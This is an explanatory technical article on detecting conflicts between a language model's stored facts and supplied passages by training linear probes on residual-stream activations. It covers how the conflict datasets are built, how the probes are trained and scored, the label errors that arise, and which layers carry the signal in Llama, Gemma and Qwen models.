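# Detecting knowledge conflicts in language models by probing intermediate residual-stream activations

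## Background: stored facts, supplied text and the residual stream

A large language model can answer a factual question from its weights, the billions of numbers fixed after training, or from the text in the prompt. When the two contradict each other, the model still produces an answer, usually a fluent one, and readers may be unable to tell from the answer alone that there was a contradiction. Researchers therefore look for signs of the contradiction inside the model. They record the numbers that the model computes while it processes the prompt, and they train a small classifier on them to separate prompts that contradict the model's stored facts from prompts that agree with them. The classifier produces its result before the model generates the first word of its answer, and it changes neither the prompt nor the weights. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream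 of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, tested whether such classifiers can detect these contradictions.

### One question and two passages

In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) asked a language model which actor played Colonel Sherman T. Potter in the television series MASH. With no supporting text, the model correctly answered Harry Morgan. They then asked again with a lookup result in the prompt that gave the answer as McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer in the same series. The model answered McLean Stevenson, in a sentence otherwise identical to its first reply.

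Suppose the prompt contains a short passage instead of a lookup result. An agreeing passage states that Harry Morgan played Colonel Potter. A conflicting passage is the same text with McLean Stevenson's name in place of Morgan's. Researchers make many of their test passages this way. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes how they pick questions whose answer is a name, find that name in the source document and replace it with another.

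A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state without any passage, and is so called because the model's weights are also known as parameters. Contextual knowledge is the information in the passage. To find out what a model has stored, researchers give it a closed-book test, which means asking the question without a passage. They need this test because the same passage can conflict with one model's stored knowledge and agree with another's. If another model gave Stevenson as its closed-book answer, the false passage would agree with that model and the true one would conflict with it. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) therefore warn in their survey of the field, *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, that anyone who uses a ready-made conflict dataset must first select the items that match what the tested model has stored.

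### How contradictions arise

Contradictions of this kind arise in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a very common design in which a search component fetches documents and places them in the prompt, so that the model can answer with information newer or more specialised than its training data. The weights are not updated, so when a fact has changed since training, the stored version contradicts the fetched document, and the document is right. But documents can also be wrong, by accident or because someone planted false text for the search component to find. Xu and colleagues name outdated weights and false documents as the two main causes of what they call context-memory conflict. Always trusting the document handles outdated weights but fails against planted text.

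The word "conflict" covers two other situations in this literature. In inter-context conflict, passages in the same prompt contradict each other, whatever the model has stored. In intra-memory conflict, the contradiction lies within the weights, so the model gives different answers when the same question is reworded. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained four small models on contradictory texts and found that intra-memory conflict appeared only in the last few layers. Below, "knowledge conflict" means context-memory conflict unless stated otherwise.

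### Following the passage in silence

We would not need to probe models' activations to detect knowledge conflicts if models reliably reported when a passage contradicted their stored facts. The *MemToC* benchmark measures how far they are from doing so, using 542 factual questions with verified answers. The researchers first ran the closed-book test on each model, requiring a best guess. They then repeated each question with the output of a tool, which is a program such as a database lookup whose result goes into the prompt. They controlled whether that output was right or wrong, so they knew which source to trust before the model replied.

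Four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters followed the tool almost regardless of whether it was right. When the closed-book answer was right and the tool was wrong, they kept the right answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases, depending on the model. When the tool was right and the closed-book answer was wrong, they followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases. When both were wrong, they still repeated the tool's value in 78.4% to 86.0% of cases. Two annotators read 120 responses to incorrect tool outputs, from these models and one model without instruction tuning, and looked for any explicit mention of the disagreement. They found none, which puts the true rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

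Models may defer more to tool outputs than to ordinary passages. Varlamov and colleagues also presented the same wrong values as retrieved snippets instead of tool outputs. In cases where the closed-book answer was also wrong, this made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct repeat the values 35 percentage points less often and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 11 points less often. The other three models showed no clear change. The *MemToC* figures therefore probably overstate how much some models defer to passages.

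Larger models are not clearly better at keeping a correct answer when the prompt contradicts it. A 70-billion-parameter Llama kept its correct answer in 21% of cases. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed a single contradicting sentence before each of 450 questions and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the contradicting name 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These rates may include many cases in which the model had no correct answer to give up, since Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly without the sentence and GPT-5.5 62%. But when the prompt also restated the model's earlier answer, Claude gave up 93.2% of its correct answers and GPT-5.5 98.2%.

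*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie et al., 2024) found that models readily accept evidence that contradicts their stored answer when it is coherent and convincing, but lean towards the stored answer when part of the supplied evidence agrees with it.

Varlamov and colleagues tried instructing the model to state any discrepancy and to answer "unknown" if it could not tell which side was right. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instruction cut the rate at which the model followed a correct tool from 88% to 24%. A classifier that only reads the model's activations cannot cause such a drop because it changes neither the prompt nor the answer, though it may not detect conflicts accurately.

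### The residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3-8B, which Meta released in 2024, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through 32 layers, each with two blocks.

The attention block moves information between positions. For each token, it assigns a weight to that token and to each earlier one, then brings in a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. The other block, a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), applies the same function to each position separately, so it can transform the information already at a position but cannot bring in information from other positions.

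Neither block overwrites the vector it works on. Each computes something and adds the result. Write h for the vector at one position as it enters a layer. The attention block acts first:

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

and the MLP then acts on the outcome:

h = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

The h on the left of the second line is the vector that goes on to the next layer. Attention also uses the vectors at earlier positions, which the notation omits. Norm stands for normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before a block uses it. *HybridNorm* (2025) compares this arrangement, known as pre-norm, with the older one, which normalises after the addition. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) traces the older arrangement to the original transformer. Zhao and colleagues' equation normalises the running vector itself before adding to it, which is not how the Llama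 models work.

The placement matters because pre-norm leaves the running vector as a plain sum. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the outputs of the attention blocks, and m₁, m₂ and so on those of the MLPs, then after L layers

h_L = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where h₀ is the vector that the token started with. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them adds something that cancels it. The value of the stream at one position after one layer is a hidden state.

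In the MASH example, the name Stevenson appears in the passage, several tokens before the end of the prompt. The model computes the first token of its answer from the hidden state at the prompt's last token, so the name can affect the answer only if attention carries it to that position. Whatever the weights supply about Colonel Potter has to reach the same position. If the two sources meet before the answer begins, the last token is the natural place to look.

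There is some direct evidence that the stored answer reaches the residual stream. In a side experiment, Varlamov and colleagues used a Jacobian lens, a technique that converts an intermediate hidden state into a ranking of the model's vocabulary, to find the rank of the model's own correct closed-book answer at the final position. They took the best rank across a broad band of layers. In cases where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went on to write the tool's wrong value, its own answer had a median rank of 1, compared with 421 for answers to unrelated questions. For gemma-2-9b-it, the figures were 2 and 538. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, the stored answer had a median rank of about 26,000. Some of the prompts contained the answer, which could explain a high rank, but the pattern held when the researchers dropped those prompts. So in some models, at least, the right answer is present in the stream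 while the model writes the wrong one. This is weaker evidence than a signal of conflict, because both answers can be present without anything in the stream marking that they disagree.

### Linear probes

Looking for a sign of conflict in the residual stream means interpreting thousands of unlabelled numbers, and there is little reason to expect any single number to represent "conflict". Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the individual coordinates have no special status. A combination of many coordinates is more likely to represent conflict.

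A linear probe searches for one. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

P(conflict) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is the constant and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps large negative totals to nearly 0 and large positive totals to nearly 1. Researchers collect hidden states from prompts with agreeing and conflicting passages, label them, and adjust w and b, but not the language model, until the probe separates the two groups as well as it can. A successful probe would give a low number for the passage about Morgan and a high one for the passage about Stevenson. It would also separate agreeing from conflicting passages for questions it wasn't trained on.

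The method comes from work on image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a separate linear classifier, called a probe, to each of many layers of a trained network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer tested, decreasing at almost every step.

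Alain and Bengio explain this by a change in the form of the information, since later layers receive nothing about the picture that earlier ones did not have. They print a photograph of a lion beside the raw computer code for the same image. The code contains everything the picture does, but only the picture would let a person recognise the lion in time to react. A probe detects only information that a weighted sum can extract. The prompt and the weights determine from the start whether the Stevenson passage contradicts the model's stored fact, but a probe on the first layer may well find nothing because the model has not yet combined the passage with that fact. Researchers prefer such a simple classifier because a powerful one might combine the two itself, and its success would then reveal little about the language model.

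Even a simple probe can fit accidents of its training data if it has thousands of adjustable weights and few examples, and Alain and Bengio warn that its measurements would then be meaningless. They also found that passing handwritten digits through an untrained network with random weights cut their probes' error from 8% to 2%, so a good score does not prove that the network has learned anything relevant. Probing has since become a standard tool for studying language models, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews its uses and methodological weaknesses. A basic weakness is that a probe can detect information in a hidden state even if that information plays no part in what the model does next.

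### Two different questions

Zhao and colleagues probe the residual stream to determine whether the passage contradicts what the model has stored (conflict detection) and, if it does, which of the two the answer will follow (source selection). Later writing often conflates these questions.

Conflict and source selection need different labels. For the Stevenson passage, the label "conflict" follows from the closed-book answer and the text of the passage, so it is settled before the model replies and is the same whichever answer the model gives. The label for source selection depends on the reply. It is "Stevenson" if the model follows the passage and "Morgan" if it keeps its stored answer.

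An experiment by Jeripity Venkata shows that the instruction alone can change whether a model follows a document that contradicts its stored facts. Five models each received 100 questions with a contradicting document, under two instructions. When told to use only the document, all five followed it essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, with the same document still present, GPT-5.5 followed it in 6.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11.8%, but Llama 4 Maverick did so in 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 in 70.8%. *Task Matters* (2025) also finds that the same passage can help or harm a model's performance, depending on whether the task calls for the passage or for stored knowledge.

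Confusing source selection with conflict detection also distorts accuracy figures. In the *MemToC* cases where the model was right and the tool was wrong, a predictor that always said the model would abandon its stored answer would be correct more than four times out of five, a respectable score for source selection, without using any activations. The same predictor would be useless for detecting conflicts because it would give the same output for the Morgan passage as for the Stevenson one.

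## How a conflict probe is built

Training a linear probe requires prompts whose correct labels researchers already know. Zhao and colleagues build theirs from items with five parts: a question, an agreeing passage, a conflicting passage, and the answer that each passage supports. Each item yields two prompts. In the MASH example, the question with the Morgan passage is labeled 0, for no conflict, and the same question with the Stevenson passage is labeled 1, for conflict. Because each question supplies one prompt of each kind, a probe that guesses at random will be right about half the time.

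### Finding the stored answer

These labels are correct only if the model has stored Morgan as the answer, so the closed-book test comes first. Zhao and colleagues run it with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable token. The common alternative, picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, might produce Morgan on one run and a different name on the next. Greedy decoding gives a repeatable answer, but it doesn't show whether another answer was almost as likely.

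The prompt opens with three demonstrations, each a question with its answer. They show the model the expected answer format, such as a bare name instead of a full sentence, which makes its answers easier to compare with the dataset's. All the experiments use the same demonstrations.

Demonstrations that include passages need more care, because one that paired a false passage with the matching false answer would encourage the model to follow passages in general. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto et al., 2024), the same group's follow-up study, avoided this by drawing demonstrations from a set-aside pool of 128 items per dataset that the model could answer correctly without a passage. Each demonstration paired the model's stored answer with a passage that agreed with it, so it favoured neither the passage nor the weights.

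### Three ways to write a conflicting passage

The conflicting passages come from three existing datasets. The first, NQSwap, comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), which uses Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries paired with Wikipedia text. A program selects questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaces every mention of that answer in the passage with another of the same type. For a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, the program changes a passage about the country declaring war on Germany in April 1917 so that it names Taiwan instead.

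In one version of the method, the replacement is the correct answer to another question in the dataset, so a probe cannot succeed just by learning that certain names are always false. Swapping also takes little effort, and researchers still use it. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), for example, draws its replacements from a bank of 76,953 names, dates and numbers.

The drawback is that the rest of the passage stays unchanged and may not fit the new answer. *Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text about the lingerie company Victoria's Secret, which Roy Raymond founded with his wife, Gaye Raymond. After the swap, the founders are Patrick Denham and his wife, Gaye Raymond. Swapped dates can produce worse mismatches, as when a passage about the 1995 season of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, became one about the "between 1652 and 1674 Buffalo Bills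 season". Hong and colleagues found such mismatches in 27.5% of the swapped passages they examined.

Hong and colleagues made their own dataset, Macnoise, by instructing GPT-3.5 (for training data) and GPT-4 (for test data) to rewrite each passage so that it still answered the question, kept about the same length and no longer supported the original answer. In the Macnoise version, John Thompson and his wife, Gaye Thompson, start Victoria's Secret, and it is John who feels embarrassed when buying lingerie in a department store. Hong and colleagues found no mismatches in a sample of GPT-4's passages. GPT-4 had made small local edits in 45% of the passages and rewritten 22% almost completely. In 24% it had only replaced the name, with one that fitted, and in 9% it had added sentences to justify the new answer.

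Both NQSwap and Macnoise start from a passage that supports the dataset's answer. That passage agrees with the model only if the model gave the same answer in the closed-book test, so questions the model got wrong can't be used. Xie and colleagues avoid this loss in ConflictQA by starting from the model's own answer. They prompt the model for an answer and a paragraph of background, which serves as the agreeing passage. They then choose a different answer and have ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. For example, when asked for the capital of the Kingdom of France, the model answers Paris and writes about the city's central location and long history as a royal centre. The conflicting passage says the capital is Néma, a town in Mauritania, and cites the French government's website as evidence.

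Xie and colleagues also keep items that the model answers wrongly, since a model can store false answers too. When asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, one model named Martin Ransohoff. The conflicting passage names Otto Preminger, who did produce it. Such cases are common in PopQA, the larger of ConflictQA's two sources. Llama2-7B, one of the two Llama models that Zhao and colleagues probed, answered 76% of PopQA's questions incorrectly. A probe trained on these items therefore cannot do well just by detecting false passages, because many passages that agree with the model's answer are also false.

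Before accepting an item, Xie and colleagues used a separate model to confirm that its passages supported their answers. That model was 99% accurate in a manual review of 200 examples. They also showed each tested model its own background paragraph and dropped the item if the model's answer changed. On PopQA, the answer changed in 4.7% of cases for Llama2-7B and 16.6% for Vicuna-33B.

The agreeing passages in ConflictQA come from a particular model, so researchers have to rebuild the dataset for every model they want to study. Xie and colleagues built versions for eight models, including Llama2-7B but not the newer Llama3-8B. Zhao and colleagues report ConflictQA probing results only for Llama2-7B, and their main results use NQSwap and Llama3-8B. All three datasets may contain cues other than the contradiction itself, such as a name that doesn't fit its surroundings.

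### Recording the activations

Zhao and colleagues run the model once on each prompt and save three vectors from every layer at the final position: the hidden state h, the attention output a and the MLP output m. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so each prompt produces 96 vectors of 4,096 numbers.

A hidden state can contain a signal that arose many layers earlier, while the attention and MLP outputs contain only what one layer contributed. Comparing these outputs with the hidden states therefore helps to show whether later layers add anything new.

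In the follow-up study, every prompt ends with a colon token. The vector that enters the first layer at that position is therefore the same whatever the passage contains, so a probe applied to it could do no better than chance.

### Fitting the classifier

Zhao and colleagues train a separate probe for each layer and each kind of vector, using the form introduced above, P(conflict) = σ(w · h + b), with a or m in place of h where needed. The formula in their paper omits the constant b, which allows the boundary between the two classes to lie anywhere. Without b, a probe must give a vector of zeros a probability of exactly 0.5.

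Training means finding the weights that make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over the training prompts:

loss = −log P(correct label) + λ (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

The logarithm is small when the probe gives the correct label a high probability. It comes to 0.11 if that probability is 90%, 0.69 if it is 50% and 2.30 if it is 10%, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The rest of the formula is the L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of all the weights, ignoring their signs. Zhao and colleagues set λ to 0.0003. At that setting, 4,096 weights with an average size of 0.1 would give a penalty of 0.12, about the same as the loss from giving the correct label a probability of 88% on every prompt.

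The L1 penalty addresses a danger that Alain and Bengio warned of, a probe with many weights and few examples. If there are fewer training prompts than weights, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. The penalty grows with the size of each weight, so weights that don't reduce the prediction error enough to offset it end up at zero. This makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training prompts.

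As a side effect, the L1 penalty favours probes that use few coordinates. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, so there is no particular reason for a conflict signal to be concentrated in a few of them. The coordinates that keep a non-zero weight therefore do not necessarily show where the model represents conflict. A probe trained with a different penalty might use other coordinates and detect conflicts about as well.

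Even a penalised probe can learn things that don't carry over to new questions, so Zhao and colleagues test it on prompts whose questions did not appear in training. A random split of the prompts would often put the Morgan passage in the training set and the Stevenson passage in the test set, although the two share a question and nearly all their text. The probe might then do well or badly on the Stevenson passage because of something it had learned about Colonel Potter. Only a split by question measures how the probe performs on questions it has never seen, which is what matters in practice.

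The researchers train each probe 20 times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, and report the average and the spread. For Llama3-8B on one dataset, that makes 1,920 training runs. The spread shows how much the result depends on chance in training, but not how much it would change with a different dataset or if the passages were written differently, which are probably the larger uncertainties.

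### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state had four numbers instead of 4,096, and training had produced the weights 1.2, −0.8, 0 and 0.5, with b = −0.3. The table shows how the probe would score the two MASH prompts, using invented hidden states.

| Coordinate | Weight | Stevenson prompt: value | Weight × value | Morgan prompt: value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.80 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
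| 2 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.9 | −0.72 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Sum | | | 2.40 | | −0.43 |
| Sum + b | | | 2.10 | | −0.73 |
| P(conflict) | | | 0.89 | | 0.33 |

The last row is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), of the row above it. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies the Stevenson prompt as a conflict and the Morgan prompt as no conflict.

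The third coordinate has the largest values, but they are nearly the same in both prompts, so they don't help distinguish them. The L1 penalty typically sets the weight of such a coordinate to zero. The probe classifies both prompts correctly, but the losses differ. The Stevenson prompt adds 0.12 to the loss because the probe gave its correct label a probability of 89%. The Morgan prompt adds 0.39 because the probe gave its correct label, no conflict, a probability of only 67%. The L1 penalty on these four weights is 0.0003 × 2.5, or less than 0.001.

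### Accuracy, AUROC and AUPRC

Zhao and colleagues score their probes in three ways. For example, a probe might assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three conflicting test prompts, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to three agreeing ones.

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions at a given threshold. At 0.5, the probe misses the conflicting prompt that scored 0.4 and wrongly flags the agreeing prompt that scored 0.6. It gets the other four right, so its accuracy is 67%.

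AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen conflicting prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen agreeing one, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking. The six prompts form nine such pairs, and the conflicting prompt scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, it can be much higher than accuracy, as it is here, if the probe ranks the prompts well but the threshold is in the wrong place.

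AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how reliable the probe's alarms are across thresholds. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of conflicts that the probe catches. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. One common way to calculate AUPRC is to go down the list from the highest score to the lowest and average the precision at each conflicting prompt. The first two prompts on the list are conflicting, so precision is 1 at both. The third conflicting prompt is fourth on the list, where three of the four alarms would be correct, so precision is 0.75. The average is 0.92.

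Unlike AUROC, precision (the share of flagged passages that do conflict) depends on how common conflicts are. A probe that flags 90% of conflicting passages and 10% of agreeing ones has 90% precision on a test set with equal numbers of each. Its precision falls to 32% if only one passage in twenty conflicts with the model's stored facts, as might happen with a good search component.

### What the probe costs, and what it leaves alone

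Once researchers have trained a probe and chosen a layer, using it on a model like Llama3-8B takes 4,096 multiplications, about as many additions and one sigmoid. The model performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, or about 8 billion. A 200-token prompt therefore takes 1.6 trillion multiplications, about 400 million times as many as the probe needs. Running all 96 probes at once would not noticeably increase the total computation.

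The probe also makes the closed-book test unnecessary at run time, since developers need that test only to build the training set. Without a probe, a developer could detect conflicts by having the model answer every question twice, with and without the passage, and checking whether the answers match. The developer could also have the model check the passage for conflicts sentence by sentence, but Zhao and colleagues consider this too slow for many applications.

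The probe works on a copy of the hidden state, writes nothing back and needs no extra instruction in the prompt, so the input and weights stay unchanged. The prompts used by Zhao and colleagues do contain the three demonstrations, but these set the answer format and are the same for conflicting and agreeing passages.

The method requires access to the model's activations. Anyone can get these for a model with downloadable weights, but if a model is available only through a company's interface, usually only the company can. A probe is also specific to one model and one layer, because its weights refer to particular coordinates of that layer's activations. The probe may no longer work if the model is trained further.

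### When the labels are wrong

A probe's quality depends on its labels, which can be wrong because the closed-book test does not always reveal what a model has stored. Random label errors lower the measured accuracy. If one test label in twenty is wrong, a perfect probe will score only 95%. Zhao and colleagues report 90% accuracy for a probe on Llama3-8B, and some of its apparent mistakes may be due to wrong labels.

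Aliases are one source of error. Hong and colleagues point out that a random swap can replace Samuel Clemens with Mark Twain, his pen name, so that the altered passage is labeled "conflict" although it contradicts nothing. This should be rare. A probably more common error occurs when the swap misses other forms of the original name. One of the questions that Hong and colleagues reproduce asks which actor plays Tobias in the series *NCIS*, and the dataset's answer is Joseph Peter Spano. The swap replaced that full name with Jaeden Lieberher but left "Joe Spano" and "Spano" unchanged, so the sentence about *NCIS* still credits the role to Spano, and the supposedly conflicting passage still supports the original answer.

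A small human evaluation by Longpre and colleagues gives an idea of how often swapped passages fail to state the intended answer. They read 80 to 100 examples of each type and marked the words that answered the question. Their choice matched the dataset's answer in 91% of original passages, and it matched the replacement in 82% of passages where another answer from the same dataset had replaced the original. Some mismatches may be disagreements about where an answer begins and ends, but that applies to the original passages too, so the nine-point gap probably comes from the swapping.

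Names also matter when researchers compare the model's closed-book answer with the dataset's. In the follow-up study, Zhao and colleagues use exact match to decide which answer a model has given. If a closed-book test applies the same rule, a model that answers "Mark Twain" when the dataset has "Samuel Clemens" will seem not to know the author. Usually the only harm is that researchers lose a usable question. Lists of aliases, which Longpre and colleagues take from the database Wikidata, can recover some of these questions.

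A lucky guess does more damage because the label then refers to a stored fact that doesn't exist. Greedy decoding produces an answer even when the model has nothing to base it on. In closed-book tests by Xie and colleagues, Llama2-7B never answered "I don't know". Guessing is easiest on yes-or-no questions, and on StrategyQA, the other source of questions for ConflictQA, the same model was right 57% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Many of those correct answers must have been luck. Xie and colleagues check for consistency by showing the model its own background paragraph, but this is unlikely to catch lucky guesses. A model that tends to follow passages will repeat the paragraph's answer even if that answer began as a guess.

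The opposite error occurs when a model has stored a fact but fails to produce it in the closed-book test. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how common this is, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the text that precedes the fact in the Wikipedia article, without the answer, and asked it to complete the statement or answer a question about it. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without that text, two in the direction the article states the fact and two in reverse. They collected eight responses to each question and required more than half to be correct.

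GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer without first reasoning at length. A normal closed-book test would miss fewer stored facts, because it asks each question in only one direction. On questions that followed the article's direction, GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored, so the test would still miss about one in six. Smaller models, which are closer to those that researchers have probed for conflicts, have stored less. In Google's Gemma3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures became more common.

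The effect of such a failure on the labels depends on the dataset. With NQSwap and Macnoise, the question drops out because the model's answer does not match the dataset's. The remaining questions tend to be about better-known facts, because obscure ones are harder to recall. Of the facts it had stored, Gemini-3-Pro recalled 85% of those from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 63% of those from the least visited. A probe trained on the remaining questions may therefore have seen few cases in which the model stores the fact only weakly.

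ConflictQA's labels can be wrong. Suppose the model that named Ransohoff as the producer of *The Cardinal* had stored Preminger's name but failed to recall it. The passage about Ransohoff would then be labeled "no conflict" and the one about Preminger "conflict", when the labels should be reversed. A passage about the film could also help the model recall the stored name, since Calderon and colleagues found that models often produce a fact when given the text that originally surrounded it.

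A more thorough closed-book test would prevent many of these errors. Calderon and colleagues find that fewer than 0.5% of facts pass their test of recall but fail their test of storage, which suggests that asking several questions and sampling several answers filters out nearly all lucky guesses. Adding a test of storage would also identify facts that the model has but cannot recall. The full procedure costs about $500 for a frontier model, and researchers would need to run it only when they build the training data.

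## Which layers carry the signal, and why

Zhao and colleagues trained probes on each of Llama3-8B's 32 layers to distinguish conflicting from agreeing NQSwap passages. Accuracy stayed at chance until about layer 8, rose to a maximum of about 90% at layers 13 and 14, and then declined slightly over the remaining layers.

AUROC peaked in the same place but started rising at the first layer. A weak signal can improve the ranking of prompts even when decisions at a fixed threshold are no better than chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the early layers contain no information about the conflict, but the AUROC curve suggests that there may be a little before layer 8.

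The signal's late start makes sense because the probe reads the final token. That token is the same in every prompt, so information about the passage can reach it only through attention, and in the early layers most of that information is still at other positions. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) measured how much a classifier could extract about supplied facts from each token of 50 questions. In the lower layers, the classifier extracted clearly more from the tokens that named the subject and the relation than from the others.

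### After the peak

The probes on attention and MLP outputs improved along with those on the hidden state up to layer 14. After that, their accuracy fell well below the hidden state's. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the hidden state after the last layer can be written as

h₃₂ = h₁₄ + (a₁₅ + m₁₅) + … + (a₃₂ + m₃₂)

If the terms in brackets contain little information about the conflict, most of what a probe finds in h₃₂ must come from h₁₄. Zhao and colleagues tentatively interpret the result to mean that the later layers carry the signal without adding much to it.

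The slight decline can occur even if no layer erases the signal. Suppose that at layer 14, along the direction the probe uses, the average conflicting prompt lies 2.5 standard deviations from the average agreeing one. If both groups follow a bell curve, the best threshold gives 89% accuracy. If later layers then add unrelated variation with half the original standard deviation, the distance between the averages stays the same, but each group spreads out by 12% and accuracy falls to 87%.

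In the image network that Alain and Bengio probed, by contrast, the probes' error fell at almost every step up to the last layer tested. But they probed for the photograph's category, which the network was trained to output. A language model is trained to predict the next token, and this training doesn't require its last layers to represent the conflict in a form that a probe can easily read.

Low probe accuracy on a block's output is also limited evidence that the block adds nothing. An attention block adds together the outputs of many heads, each with its own attention weights. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) trained probes to identify the relation between two people or things in a text, such as parent and child. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 86.8% using the combined state at the attention block and 91.1% using the contributions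 of individual heads. If conflict information behaves in the same way, a few late heads could be adding some that a probe on the sum misses. Later layers may also use the signal without repeating it, which would fit with the later peak, by a few layers, of probes that predict which source the answer will follow.

### Comparing models by depth

Llama2-7B also has 32 layers, and its probes perform best at around the same depth, layers 13 and 14, on NQSwap, Macnoise and ConflictQA. These datasets produce their conflicting passages in different ways, so the location of the peak probably doesn't depend on the clumsy text that automatic name swaps can leave behind. The agreement between the two Llama models is less informative because their designs are very similar.

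Dividing a layer's number by the model's total gives its relative depth, which helps when comparing models with different numbers of layers. In both Llama models, accuracy peaks at a relative depth of 41% to 44%. In Llama3-8B, it starts to rise at about 25%. These percentages are approximate because some researchers count layers from zero and others from one, which shifts every figure by about 3 percentage points in a 32-layer model. The same relative depth also need not mean the same stage of processing in two different models.

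In Gemma2-9B, which has 42 layers, Zhao and colleagues found a curve of the same general shape. AUROC on NQSwap rose from the first layer to the middle ones and then fell, most of all for attention and MLP outputs. If the peak were at the same relative depth as in the Llama models, it would be at layer 17 or 18, but it may be deeper. The researchers later edited activations to change which source the model followed, and they report that this works best in roughly the layers where detection is most accurate. The layers they chose to edit are therefore a rough guide to where the signal is strongest. They chose layers 23 to 25 and 29 to 31 in Gemma2-9B, at depths of 55% to 74%, and layers 13 to 16 in Llama3-8B.

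### The Qwen measurements

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) found a different pattern in Alibaba's Qwen models. The paper introduces ProbeRAG, which uses a conflict probe to improve answers based on retrieved documents. Before building it, the researchers gave the models pairs of statements, one that agreed with the model's stored knowledge and one that contradicted it. They then measured how far apart the hidden states for the two groups were at different layers.

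Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. JSD is zero if the distributions are identical. With logarithms to base 2, its maximum is 1, which it reaches when the distributions don't overlap at all. With natural logarithms the maximum would be 0.693, and since one of the reported values is 0.698, the scale presumably runs from 0 to 1.

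The table gives the reported values, with relative depth in brackets. The depths are calculated on the assumption that these are the Qwen3 models, which come in the same four sizes and have 28, 36, 36 and 64 layers.

| Layer | 0.6B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.213 (7%) | 0.252 (6%) | 0.324 (6%) | 0.267 (3%) |
| 4 | 0.294 (14%) | 0.315 (11%) | 0.545 (11%) | 0.318 (6%) |
| 8 | 0.221 (29%) | 0.324 (22%) | 0.232 (22%) | 0.458 (13%) |
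| 16 | 0.343 (57%) | 0.246 (44%) | 0.474 (44%) | 0.663 (25%) |
| 32 | – | 0.432 (89%) | 0.655 (89%) | 0.480 (50%) |
| 64 | – | – | – | 0.698 (100%) |

In every model, the divergence is largest at the deepest layer measured. The researchers report that it clearly increases with depth, which they attribute to lower layers encoding surface features and higher layers encoding abstract properties such as conflict.

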